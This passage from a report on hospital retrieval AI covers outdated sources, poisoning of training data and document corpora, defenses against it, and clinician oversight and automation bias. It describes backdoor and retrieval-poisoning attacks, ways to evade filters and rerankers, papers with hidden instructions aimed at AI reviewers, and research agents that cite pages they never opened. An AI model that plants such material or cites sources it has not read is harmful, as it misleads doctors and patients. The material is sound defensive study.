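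For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states in June 2026, with web search enabled. In English, 6% of the answers were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate for other reasons. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20% were outdated. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters an old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, five business days after the election instead of five calendar days, so a voter who relied on it could be two days late.

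The researchers chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the rates are probably higher than for the whole country. They also asked each question only once per language and used developer interfaces for all but one model. The Arizona result still shows that web search doesn't guarantee a current answer. The researchers think the current rule was hard to find online, and they advise election offices to check their websites for old pages and PDFs. OpenAI's approach was to change the source. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works, a partner organization.

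### A maintenance procedure

A hospital controls its own corpus, so it can prevent most of these failures with records that a program can read. For the ramipril label, the records might look like this:

| Field | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in severe kidney impairment | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Effective from | March 1, 2023 | June 1, 2026 |
| Effective until | May 31, 2026 | (open) |
| Superseded by | New label | (none) |
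| Last checked | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |

The procedure then has five steps:

1. A named person checks the official sources on a fixed schedule and fills in these fields. When a new label arrives, the same person closes the old record and searches the corpus for copies of the old limit in summaries, protocols and saved PDFs.
2. Before ranking the passages, the software removes every document that is not in force on the date the question concerns. If nothing relevant remains, the system declines to answer.
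3. The software puts the validity period into the model's input in words, next to the passage.
4. After each change, a pharmacist adds a test question with the old and new answers, and the hospital reruns the whole set whenever the corpus or the model changes.
5. The answer shows the doctor the source, the date it took effect and the date someone last checked it.

The checking schedule determines how many entries are out of date at any time. Suppose a formulary has 1,000 entries and 250 change each year. With monthly checks, a change goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so about 10 entries are out of date at once (250 ÷ 24). Weekly checks reduce that to between 2 and 3. A year after its training cutoff, a model answering from memory lacks all 250 changes.

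The second step removes documents that are no longer valid, whatever their age, because an old label can still be in force. Ouyang and colleagues' search engine ranked older documents lower, which cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but also cut the share with a current document from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points with a ranking that combined relevance, date and signs that a document had been replaced. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document up the ranking. A filter also depends on correct dates, so one typing error in "effective until" can hide the current label. The hospital should keep the old labels in an archive for questions about past treatment.

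The fourth step needs recently changed facts. All 12 models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were at or near perfect accuracy on medical reversals from years earlier, but on recent ones Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o 76%. A test of only settled facts would have missed that drop. The pharmacist should also ask about ramipril by its brand name, ask whether 5 mg is acceptable for the patient, and ask about a drug whose limit hasn't changed. Each reply counts as new, old, both or declined, and even one "old" is reason to check whether the figure came from a leftover document or the model's memory.

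The date on the screen can help the doctor catch what the first four steps miss, but if it is only a publication date, the doctor has to guess whether the label still applies. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* recommends that biomedical AI tools show dates and sources, flag retractions automatically and make it easy to report errors. In a hospital, error reports should go to the person who maintains the records, because that person can correct the entry the same day.

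## Protecting the sources from poisoning

A maintenance schedule protects the formulary against honest mistakes, but someone could also deliberately add a false ramipril limit to the sources. Poisoning means planting false material so that a model repeats it. An attacker can plant it in training data, where it affects what the model recalls, or in a corpus, where it affects what the model retrieves.

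### False material in training data

Much training text comes from the public web, so an attacker can add to it by publishing pages or editing existing ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

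Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This kind of hidden behavior is called a backdoor.

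The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

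The result covers a narrow behavior. Ordinary text contains nothing about what should follow a meaningless trigger phrase, so nothing in the training data contradicted the planted documents. Every page that gives the right ramipril limit would contradict a false one, so an attacker would probably need more documents to outweigh those pages. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

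Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of false medical claims in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, summarized in AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry in a US government patient-safety digest. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the model then produced 4.8% more harmful content. The increase is modest, but a buyer would have trouble noticing it because the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on managing AI in hospitals, concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety.

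The two studies leave open how many articles an attacker would need to plant a false fact in a much larger model. If success depends on the share of poisoned text, poisoning 0.001% of OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take 46 million tokens, or about 92,000 articles of the same length. If it depends only on the number of articles, 2,000 would still be enough. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters, but they tested backdoors, not false facts.

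### Two conditions for a planted passage

To poison a retrieval system, an attacker doesn't need to influence training at all. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. It has to rank high enough in the search to reach the model's input, and once there it has to sway the answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

p(planted answer) = p(passage retrieved) × p(planted answer | passage retrieved)

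Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three public question sets and picked a false answer to each question. They then planted five passages per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. The attacker in this experiment could not read the corpus or query the model.

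On the first question set, both conditions mattered. Text that matched the question but didn't support the false answer filled the search results, yet it led to that answer only 3% of the time. Text that supported the false answer but wasn't written to rank highly made up about half of the results and led to that answer 69% of the time.

These success rates are close to a worst case. The system gave the model five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model's input often contained only planted passages. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passages, again with five planted ones, and the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without a defense, the attack still succeeded on 67%, 87% and 64% of questions from the same three sets. Genuine passages therefore help, but they don't reliably prevent the attack.

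A planted passage can cause errors without being especially persuasive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy for every model and task, by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages, true or false, changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. The style of writing made little difference, so a pharmacist can't expect a planted dose limit to sound suspicious.

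Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *UniC-RAG* that one passage can also affect many questions. They planted 100 passages in corpora with millions of texts and attacked 500 to 2,000 questions at once, with a success rate above 90%. But success meant producing the same output for every question, such as a harmful link or a refusal to answer, rather than a different false dose for each drug. Doctors would probably notice within hours if the system answered every question with the same link, while a single wrong ramipril limit could go unnoticed for months.

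Geng and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows which embedding model the search uses. Real systems often have features that the experiments left out. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that published attacks became much weaker when the system split documents into passages and used a second model to rerank the results. An attack adapted to these steps was more successful, so these steps offer little protection against an attacker who expects them.

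### Who can write to the corpus

All of these retrieval experiments assume that the attacker can add text to the corpus, so their success rates apply only once an attacker has that access. If a hospital estimates a 1% yearly chance that an attacker gains write access, a 97% success rate means the yearly risk of a successful attack is just under 1%.

To poison a closed hospital library, an attacker needs a staff account, a staff member's help, or a way to get a doctored document in through the normal process. For example, the attacker could publish a false PDF that a pharmacist downloads and imports. A library that only imports documents directly from the regulator is much harder to poison than one that accepts files from any employee.

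The publisher of a licensed law database decides what goes in, and the law firm usually can't inspect the publisher's controls. Court judgments are hard to forge because the court holds the original. But some products may also search documents that the parties to a case have filed or that the firm has uploaded. An opponent's brief can then enter the corpus without a security breach, so the firm should ask whether the system can search such documents separately from judgments.

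Anyone can publish on the open web, but a planted page has to compete for a high rank. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested what happens when such a page ranks first, using small artificial versions of the web with one false article at the top of the search results. Accuracy collapsed for every leading model tested, even though the models could search freely and true sources were available. The models did not search noticeably more than usual, and their stated confidence stayed high.

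Planted pages have also affected real chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some prompts were leading questions, which probably raised the rate. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that only 5% of answers repeated such claims. They attribute these repetitions more to gaps in reliable coverage than to successful manipulation.

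Planted pages may be most likely to affect the answers to questions that few other pages cover, such as the dose limit of a rarely used drug for patients with kidney failure.

Planted text can also contain instructions instead of false facts. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei that found researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive.

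### Why a poisoned source passes the citation checks

Suppose an attacker changes the ramipril limit in the hospital's stored label from 2.5 mg to 10 mg. When a doctor asks for the limit, the system answers "10 mg" and cites the label. This citation meets all four conditions for a sound one: the label exists, the hospital has approved it as a source, it now lists 10 mg, and the model took the figure from it.

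A word-for-word check of the quotation also succeeds. So does the experiment in which a pharmacist changes the value in the passage and asks again, because the answer changes with it. A system that always answers from its documents will repeat the poisoned limit every time, while one that sometimes answers from memory may give the right limit by accident.

Comparing an answer with its source passage won't reveal that the passage itself has been poisoned. To detect that, a hospital has to compare the passage with something the attacker can't change. When a pharmacist approves a drug label, a program can compute its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hospital stores the fingerprints on a separate system and recomputes them from the current labels every night. A mismatch shows that the label has changed since the pharmacist approved it.

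A fingerprint can't reveal that a document was already false when the pharmacist approved it. To detect that, the pharmacist has to compare the document with a copy obtained directly from the regulator. A doctor who suspects an answer similarly needs a link to the official label, because opening the cited passage only shows the false limit again.

### Finding and removing the poison

After a hospital approves a system, the retrieval corpus is easier to poison than the model's weights, because the corpus keeps changing while the weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new model. But poison in the corpus is also much easier to deal with.

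| | Poison in the weights | Poison in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| When an attacker can plant it | Before or during any round of training | At any time, including after approval |
| Who can keep it out | The developer | Whoever controls the corpus |
| How to find it | Test questions, which miss a backdoor unless they include its trigger | A search for the false text, or a comparison with official copies |
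| How to remove it | Retraining, or further training with uncertain results | Deleting the passage |
| Which answers it affected | Unknown | Every logged answer whose input included the passage |

The last row is the most useful after an incident. Suppose a pharmacist discovers the false 10 mg limit on March 17, and records show the edited label entered the corpus on March 3. If the system logs which passages it gave the model for each answer, the hospital can list every answer that relied on that label. If there are 40, it can call the doctors who received them and check those patients' prescriptions the same day.

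This works only if the hospital has set up the log in advance. The log has to record the exact version of each passage, because the corrected label may keep the same identifier. Deleting the passage doesn't correct a dose that a doctor has already copied into a patient's record.

If the poison is in the model's weights, the hospital can't list which past answers it affected. A developer who found 250 planted documents in the training data could delete them from the dataset, but the model would already have learned from them. The developer would have to train a new model without them, or keep training the old one on clean text and test whether the planted behavior was gone.

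### Controlling access and approved sources

The first defense for a closed library is to limit who can change it. The hospital can give write access to a few named people, require a second person to approve each change, and give the system that answers doctors' questions read-only access. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends access-controlled tools and checks on where retrieved content came from.

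Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of protection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 studies of attacks and 56 of defenses. Of the attack studies, 42 dealt mainly with planting material before retrieval, but only 4 of the defense studies dealt mainly with protecting the integrity of the corpus. A hospital therefore has good reasons to control access but few measurements of how much doing so reduces the risk.

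On the open web, the closest equivalent is an allowlist, which restricts the search to approved websites. This excludes pages that an attacker puts up on a new domain. Pages on approved sites can still be false, though, and an allowlist offers little protection if a site on it lets the public edit pages or upload files. A shorter list is safer, but the system will find answers to fewer questions.

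### Filtering the retrieved passages

Other defenses try to spot planted passages after the search. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the fact that a passage written to meet both conditions tends to repeat words from the question and the planted answer. A small model first answers the question from each passage on its own. A program then calculates

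frequency density = occurrences of question and answer words in the passage / number of distinct words in the passage

One filter against poisoning removes passages in which the density of words from the question and answer is above a chosen threshold. If those words occur 30 times in a passage with 60 distinct words, the density is 0.5. A genuine row from a dosing table might also have a high density, because it contains little except the drug's name, the kidney function and the dose. A hospital should therefore test the filter on its own labels before relying on it.

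Munir and colleagues compared three defenses with 50 retrieved passages. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and combines the results. TrustRAG scores how trustworthy each passage seems. Their own system, TRIS, removes passages that differ from the majority or have wording typical of the published attack. The table shows the percentage of questions that got the planted answer and the percentage that got the correct one. Questions in the second set usually require two documents to answer.

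| System | First set: planted | First set: correct | Two-document set: planted | Two-document set: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 76 | – | 74 |
| Attack, no defense | 67 | 33 | 87 | 13 |
| RobustRAG | 2 | 63 | 1 | 5 |
| TrustRAG | 2 | 74 | 11 | 57 |
| TRIS | 3 | 74 | 14 | 58 |

All three defenses blocked most attacks on both sets. Munir and colleagues, who developed TRIS, acknowledge that competing defenses do about as well when properly tuned. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defense. When the researchers reworded the planted passages to avoid the wording filter, TRIS gave the planted answer to 32% of the questions in the first set, up from 3%.

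Adding a check by a language model reduced this to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but the check took 16 to 19 seconds per question. It removes passages that strongly contradict the model's memorized facts, which is a problem for a hospital that has just lowered a dose limit. If the model has memorized the old ramipril limit of 5 mg, the genuine new label will contradict it. The check is supposed to keep passages that appear to be legitimate updates. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training cutoff, it removed none of the 50 genuine passages. But the model had no memorized facts about those events for the passages to contradict, whereas it may have strongly memorized the old ramipril limit.

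Changing the search method has a similar weakness. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) attacked a collection of about 68,000 computer security documents. Search by meaning alone retrieved the planted documents in 38% of 50 attempts. Adding keyword search reduced this to 0%, but attacks designed for both kinds of search succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts. The combined search may therefore be no safer than search by meaning alone against an attacker who prepares for it.

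False alarms also limit the detection of poisoned sources. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the answer and recur across several retrieved passages. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned searches and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 questions were poisoned, it would catch about 9 and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real.

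The detector did worse when genuine passages agreed with one another. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, it raised a false alarm 39% of the time. It can detect that several passages push the model toward the same answer, but it cannot distinguish passages that agree because the answer is true from passages that agree because one attacker wrote them all.

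### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG limits the effect of a single planted passage. The model processes each passage separately, so a false passage can't affect how it processes the others. The system then keeps the answers or keywords that enough passages support. This defense works well when many genuine passages contain the answer.

Dose limits are a harder case. If the search returns the genuine ramipril label, five planted passages, and four that don't mention the limit, the planted figure wins by five to one. Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that need two documents, because no single passage contains the whole answer. In Munir and colleagues' main test, RobustRAG answered only 5% of those questions correctly. A less strict setting reached 67% in a test of 30 questions, with 3% planted answers. Each question took 31 to 36 calls to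 the model, which takes far more computation than a single answer.

A hospital that controls its corpus can use a simpler rule than a vote. It can keep only one document in force for each dose limit and block any other document that states that limit until a pharmacist has reviewed it. Five planted passages would then trigger a review instead of outvoting the label. An attacker could still edit the genuine label, so the hospital also needs the fingerprints.

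### Tracing a bad answer to its passage

Once someone has recognized an answer as wrong, software can help find the passage responsible. Wang and colleagues do this using attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that reflect how strongly each token influences the processing of others. Their method averages the highest weights in each passage during the writing of the answer. It repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages so that several planted passages don't hide one another's influence.

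On one question set with planted instructions, 95% of the texts the method flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. It took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for an earlier method. If the hospital can't access the weights of the model that wrote the answer, it can run the analysis on an open model instead, though the two models may not have relied on the same passage.

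A pharmacist may not need this tool when the answer is short and has a good citation, because the false limit is in the cited passage. The tool is more useful for a long answer based on dozens of passages, but tracing starts only after someone has questioned the answer. A doctor might immediately notice a limit of 250 mg but not suspect one of 10 mg, which is an ordinary adult dose of ramipril.

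## Setting up human review that catches errors

A false limit of 10 mg does no harm if the doctor opens the official label before prescribing. The main argument for retrieval relies on checks like this. Every model makes some errors, but a citation is supposed to let a person find them. Human oversight is a person's practical ability to notice a wrong output and stop or correct it before it does harm. For a citation to provide it, four things have to happen:

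1. The citation lets the doctor check the answer.
2. The doctor does check it.
3. The check reveals the error.
4. The doctor finds the error before the patient takes the dose.

The share of errors that citations help to catch is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

share caught = p(checkable) × p(checked) × p(found) × p(in time)

One weak step is enough to make the whole product small.

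### What a citation adds

A doctor can also check a dose that a model recalled from memory by looking up the limit on the ramipril label. A citation saves the work of finding the right page, but only if the cited passage settles the question. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a retrieval system they built for dermatology. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. They judged that 61% of the cited passages supported the answer, and that 80% of the answers had at least one supporting passage.

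AI agents that search the open web often cite pages they haven't opened. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2% to 2.3% of the links it cited, depending on the set of questions. Two models that used OpenAI's search tool opened 9% to 30%. An agent can learn something from the extracts in the search results, but a doctor who opens the link may read more of the page than the agent did.

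### How often people open citations

Three studies recorded what people did with citations. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center logged a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own, and about two-thirds of the participants saw citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

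| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in Google's AI summary | About 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address | 9.8% of answers with citations (193 of 1,976) |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |

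None of these people were treating a patient, and most Google searches have little at stake, so doctors may check sources more often. But the students clicked few references even though their task was to judge accuracy. The 9.8% is also an upper limit on the share of sources people read, because someone can see a web address without reading the page.

People report checking much more often than this. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. 39 said that they never verify answers, and 14 said that they always do. The question covered any kind of verification, including asking a friend, so the answers don't contradict the click rates. But a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors open citations should look at the system's logs rather than a survey.

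Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a weak check, because a model that recalled the wrong ramipril limit the first time may well recall it again. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some of those who trusted chatbots most asked the same chatbot to confirm its answer.

### Do citations make people too trusting?

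Citations might do harm if people take them as proof and stop thinking. Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants unknowingly saw random citations, taken from other people's questions. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that random ones raised it by 0.27 less. Random citations therefore raised trust by only 0.13 points, about a third of the full effect.

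Warren and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with source or confidence labels. The labels slightly changed how people first judged the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were skeptical of the medical answers whichever label they saw.

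Sources can even make people more careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers, some of them wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with clickable sources, while explanations increased their reliance on right and wrong answers alike. For the general public, there is little evidence that citations by themselves do much harm, and a buyer should worry more about a fluent explanation without a source.

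### Whether professionals find the error

Professionals know more than the public, but they too are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

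Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the planted errors was probably larger.

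Those physicians and radiologists saw no citations. Chanda and colleagues gave physicians citations and made sure they read them. The 46 participants first answered each of 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. The table shows the outcomes when a physician's first answer differed from CORA's and one of the two was right.

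| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when a passage seemed to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. In the ramipril case, such a passage could come from the genuine label but cover a different level of kidney function.

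The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A tempting wrong answer might lead a physician both to switch to it and to see support for it in the passage, in which case the citation wouldn't have caused the switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. The study therefore doesn't show whether citations made physicians worse at rejecting errors, but it does show that physicians often miss errors even after reading the cited passages.

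The published percentages also give a rough value for p(found). CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and for 13 of those, most of the physicians saw no support in any citation. Reading the passages therefore exposed about 54% of the errors, but it also raised false alarms on 25 correct answers for which the physicians saw no support.

One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that notes by physicians who received a chatbot's assessment could not be reliably told apart from notes by those who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison covered all notes, not just those where the chatbot was wrong, so it could have missed a few cases where physicians accepted the chatbot's errors.

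### What a full check costs

The students who checked answers for Fan and colleagues spent five minutes on each claim, or about an hour per answer. If a hospital's doctors ask 200 questions a day, checking every claim at that speed would take about 200 hours a day. Drug labels are quicker to read than the academic papers the students had to understand, but no hospital could spare even 20 hours a day.

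People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

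*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias, so it is unclear whether a hurried doctor would check even less. The timing of the check also matters. A pharmacist who reviews a dose before dispensing it can still stop an error, but auditing last week's answers can only prevent later ones. When an AI agent acts on the answer itself, there may be no chance for a person to check it first.

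### Comparing the errors that get through

The number of wrong answers that doctors act on depends on both the system and the review:

errors reaching the user = answers × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Here the share caught includes errors that doctors notice without opening a source. Suppose that a recall system gets 10% of answers wrong and that doctors catch 60% of the errors, because the lack of a source prompts them to look up the label. A retrieval system gets only 5% wrong, but the citations reassure the doctors and they catch only 20%. These numbers are illustrative. For 1,000 answers:

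- Recall: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40
- Retrieval: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40

Retrieval has halved the error rate, yet just as many wrong doses get through.

This result depends on doctors catching most of the errors in recalled answers. If they caught fewer than half, more than 50 would get through, and retrieval would be safer even if doctors caught none of its errors. The radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan saw no citations and still accepted many wrong suggestions, so a 60% catch rate for recall looks optimistic. A retrieval system that halves the error rate is therefore probably safer even with weak review.

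The table shows what a hospital with the retrieval system could gain by improving it.

| Change | Error rate | Share caught | Errors reaching the user per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| Halve the error rate | 2.5% | 20% | 20 |
| Triple the share caught | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| Both | 2.5% | 60% | 10 |

From this starting point, lowering the error rate by one percentage point prevents 8 uncaught errors per 1,000 answers. Raising the share of errors caught by one point prevents only half an uncaught error, so that share must rise 16 points to have the same effect. Review has more room to improve, though, because the share caught can rise by 80 points and the error rate can fall by at most 5.

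The two rates also affect each other. In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Software that blocked every wrong answer that seemed to lack support would have removed 25 of CORA's wrong answers, but the physicians had rejected 23 of those themselves. The number of correct answers they gave up would have fallen only from 17 to 15. An automatic check helps most when it stops errors that people would miss, such as a dose from the wrong row of a table.

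### Putting the evidence next to the claim

The easiest improvement is probably to show the quoted passage beside the dose, so that the doctor doesn't have to open the citation. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. If doctors opened citations for 10% of answers and found 54% of the errors when they did, about 47 wrong answers would get through. If doctors read the passage for every answer and still found 54% of the errors, about 23 would get through. The second figure is a best case, because the 54% comes from physicians whose task was to judge the passages.

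Some evidence suggests that people want this design and that it works. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts are easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI when checking its output was easier than doing the task alone.

The display should also mark unsupported claims. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for summaries of witness testimony. In one example, a summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony contained the amount but didn't mention life insurance, so the software marked the citation as insufficient. In a dosing answer, marking claims this way would help the doctor see which parts to look up. False warnings are a risk,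 as with any automatic checker.

Omissions are harder to notice because a doctor can only click on sentences that are in the answer. The same prototype extracts the key facts from the testimony, then lists those that the summary leaves out or covers only partly. For ramipril, the hospital could list in advance what an answer should cover: kidney function, potassium level, other blood pressure drugs, and pregnancy. The system would show any item the answer doesn't address. Farzi and colleagues haven't tested the prototype with users, so we don't know how many omissions such a list would catch.

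The doctor could also write down an answer before seeing the system's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance. It isn't enough by itself, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still gave up correct answers. It also adds little when the doctor doesn't know the limit. In that case, a second person, such as a pharmacist, could look up the dose without seeing the system's answer.

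### Reviewing the claims that can do harm

Like the automatic check, human review should focus on the one or two claims where an error could injure the patient, such as the dose limit. Checking one claim in each of 200 answers, at five minutes per claim, takes about 17 hours a day instead of 200 hours. If the passage is already on the screen and each check takes half a minute, the total falls below two hours, shared among all the doctors who asked.

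The software should use fixed rules to choose which claims the reviewer checks, such as selecting any number followed by a unit of dose. If it selects claims with low model confidence, it will miss errors with high model confidence. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the answer and an easy way to do so, since people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes extra work.

### Measuring the share caught with planted errors

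The hospital can use the error formula only if it knows what share of errors its own doctors catch. It can measure this by planting errors, as the researchers in Pakistan did. A pharmacist prepares answers with known mistakes, mixes them with correct ones, and counts how many of the flawed answers the doctors reject. If they reject 60 of 100, the share caught is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points.

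This test is safest on practice cases. Doctors probably pay more attention in a test than on a busy ward, so the result is likely to be too high. To test during real work, a hospital needs software that reveals each planted error as soon as the doctor accepts it and blocks the prescription until the doctor has seen the correction.

The planted errors should resemble the ones that people miss. An obviously wrong limit, such as 250 mg, tests almost nothing. A better test is a limit of 10 mg with a genuine quotation from the row for healthy kidneys, when the patient's kidneys are impaired. The hospital should report results separately for errors with and without apparent support, because a combined average can hide a serious weakness. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their correct answers 65% of the time overall, but only 35% when the wrong answer seemed supported.

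The pharmacist should also include correct answers and count how many of these the doctors reject, because a doctor who rejects everything would catch every planted error but get no benefit from the system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. These generally include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device. They also include systems that help judges research the law. A law firm's own research tool generally isn't included, but lawyers have their own duty to verify what they file. A general chatbot's classification depends largely on the purpose for which the provider offers it, so a doctor's question about ramipril doesn't by itself make the chatbot high-risk.

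| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 12, records | The system must automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13, transparency | The organization using the system must be able to interpret its output, and must receive instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations |
| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
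| 26, duties of users | The organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these articles requires citations. A recall-only system could comply if its provider documented its accuracy, logged its use and gave its overseers a workable way to catch errors. Retrieval helps, because a doctor can interpret a dose more easily with the drug label beside it. But links do little to meet the oversight requirement if nobody opens them.

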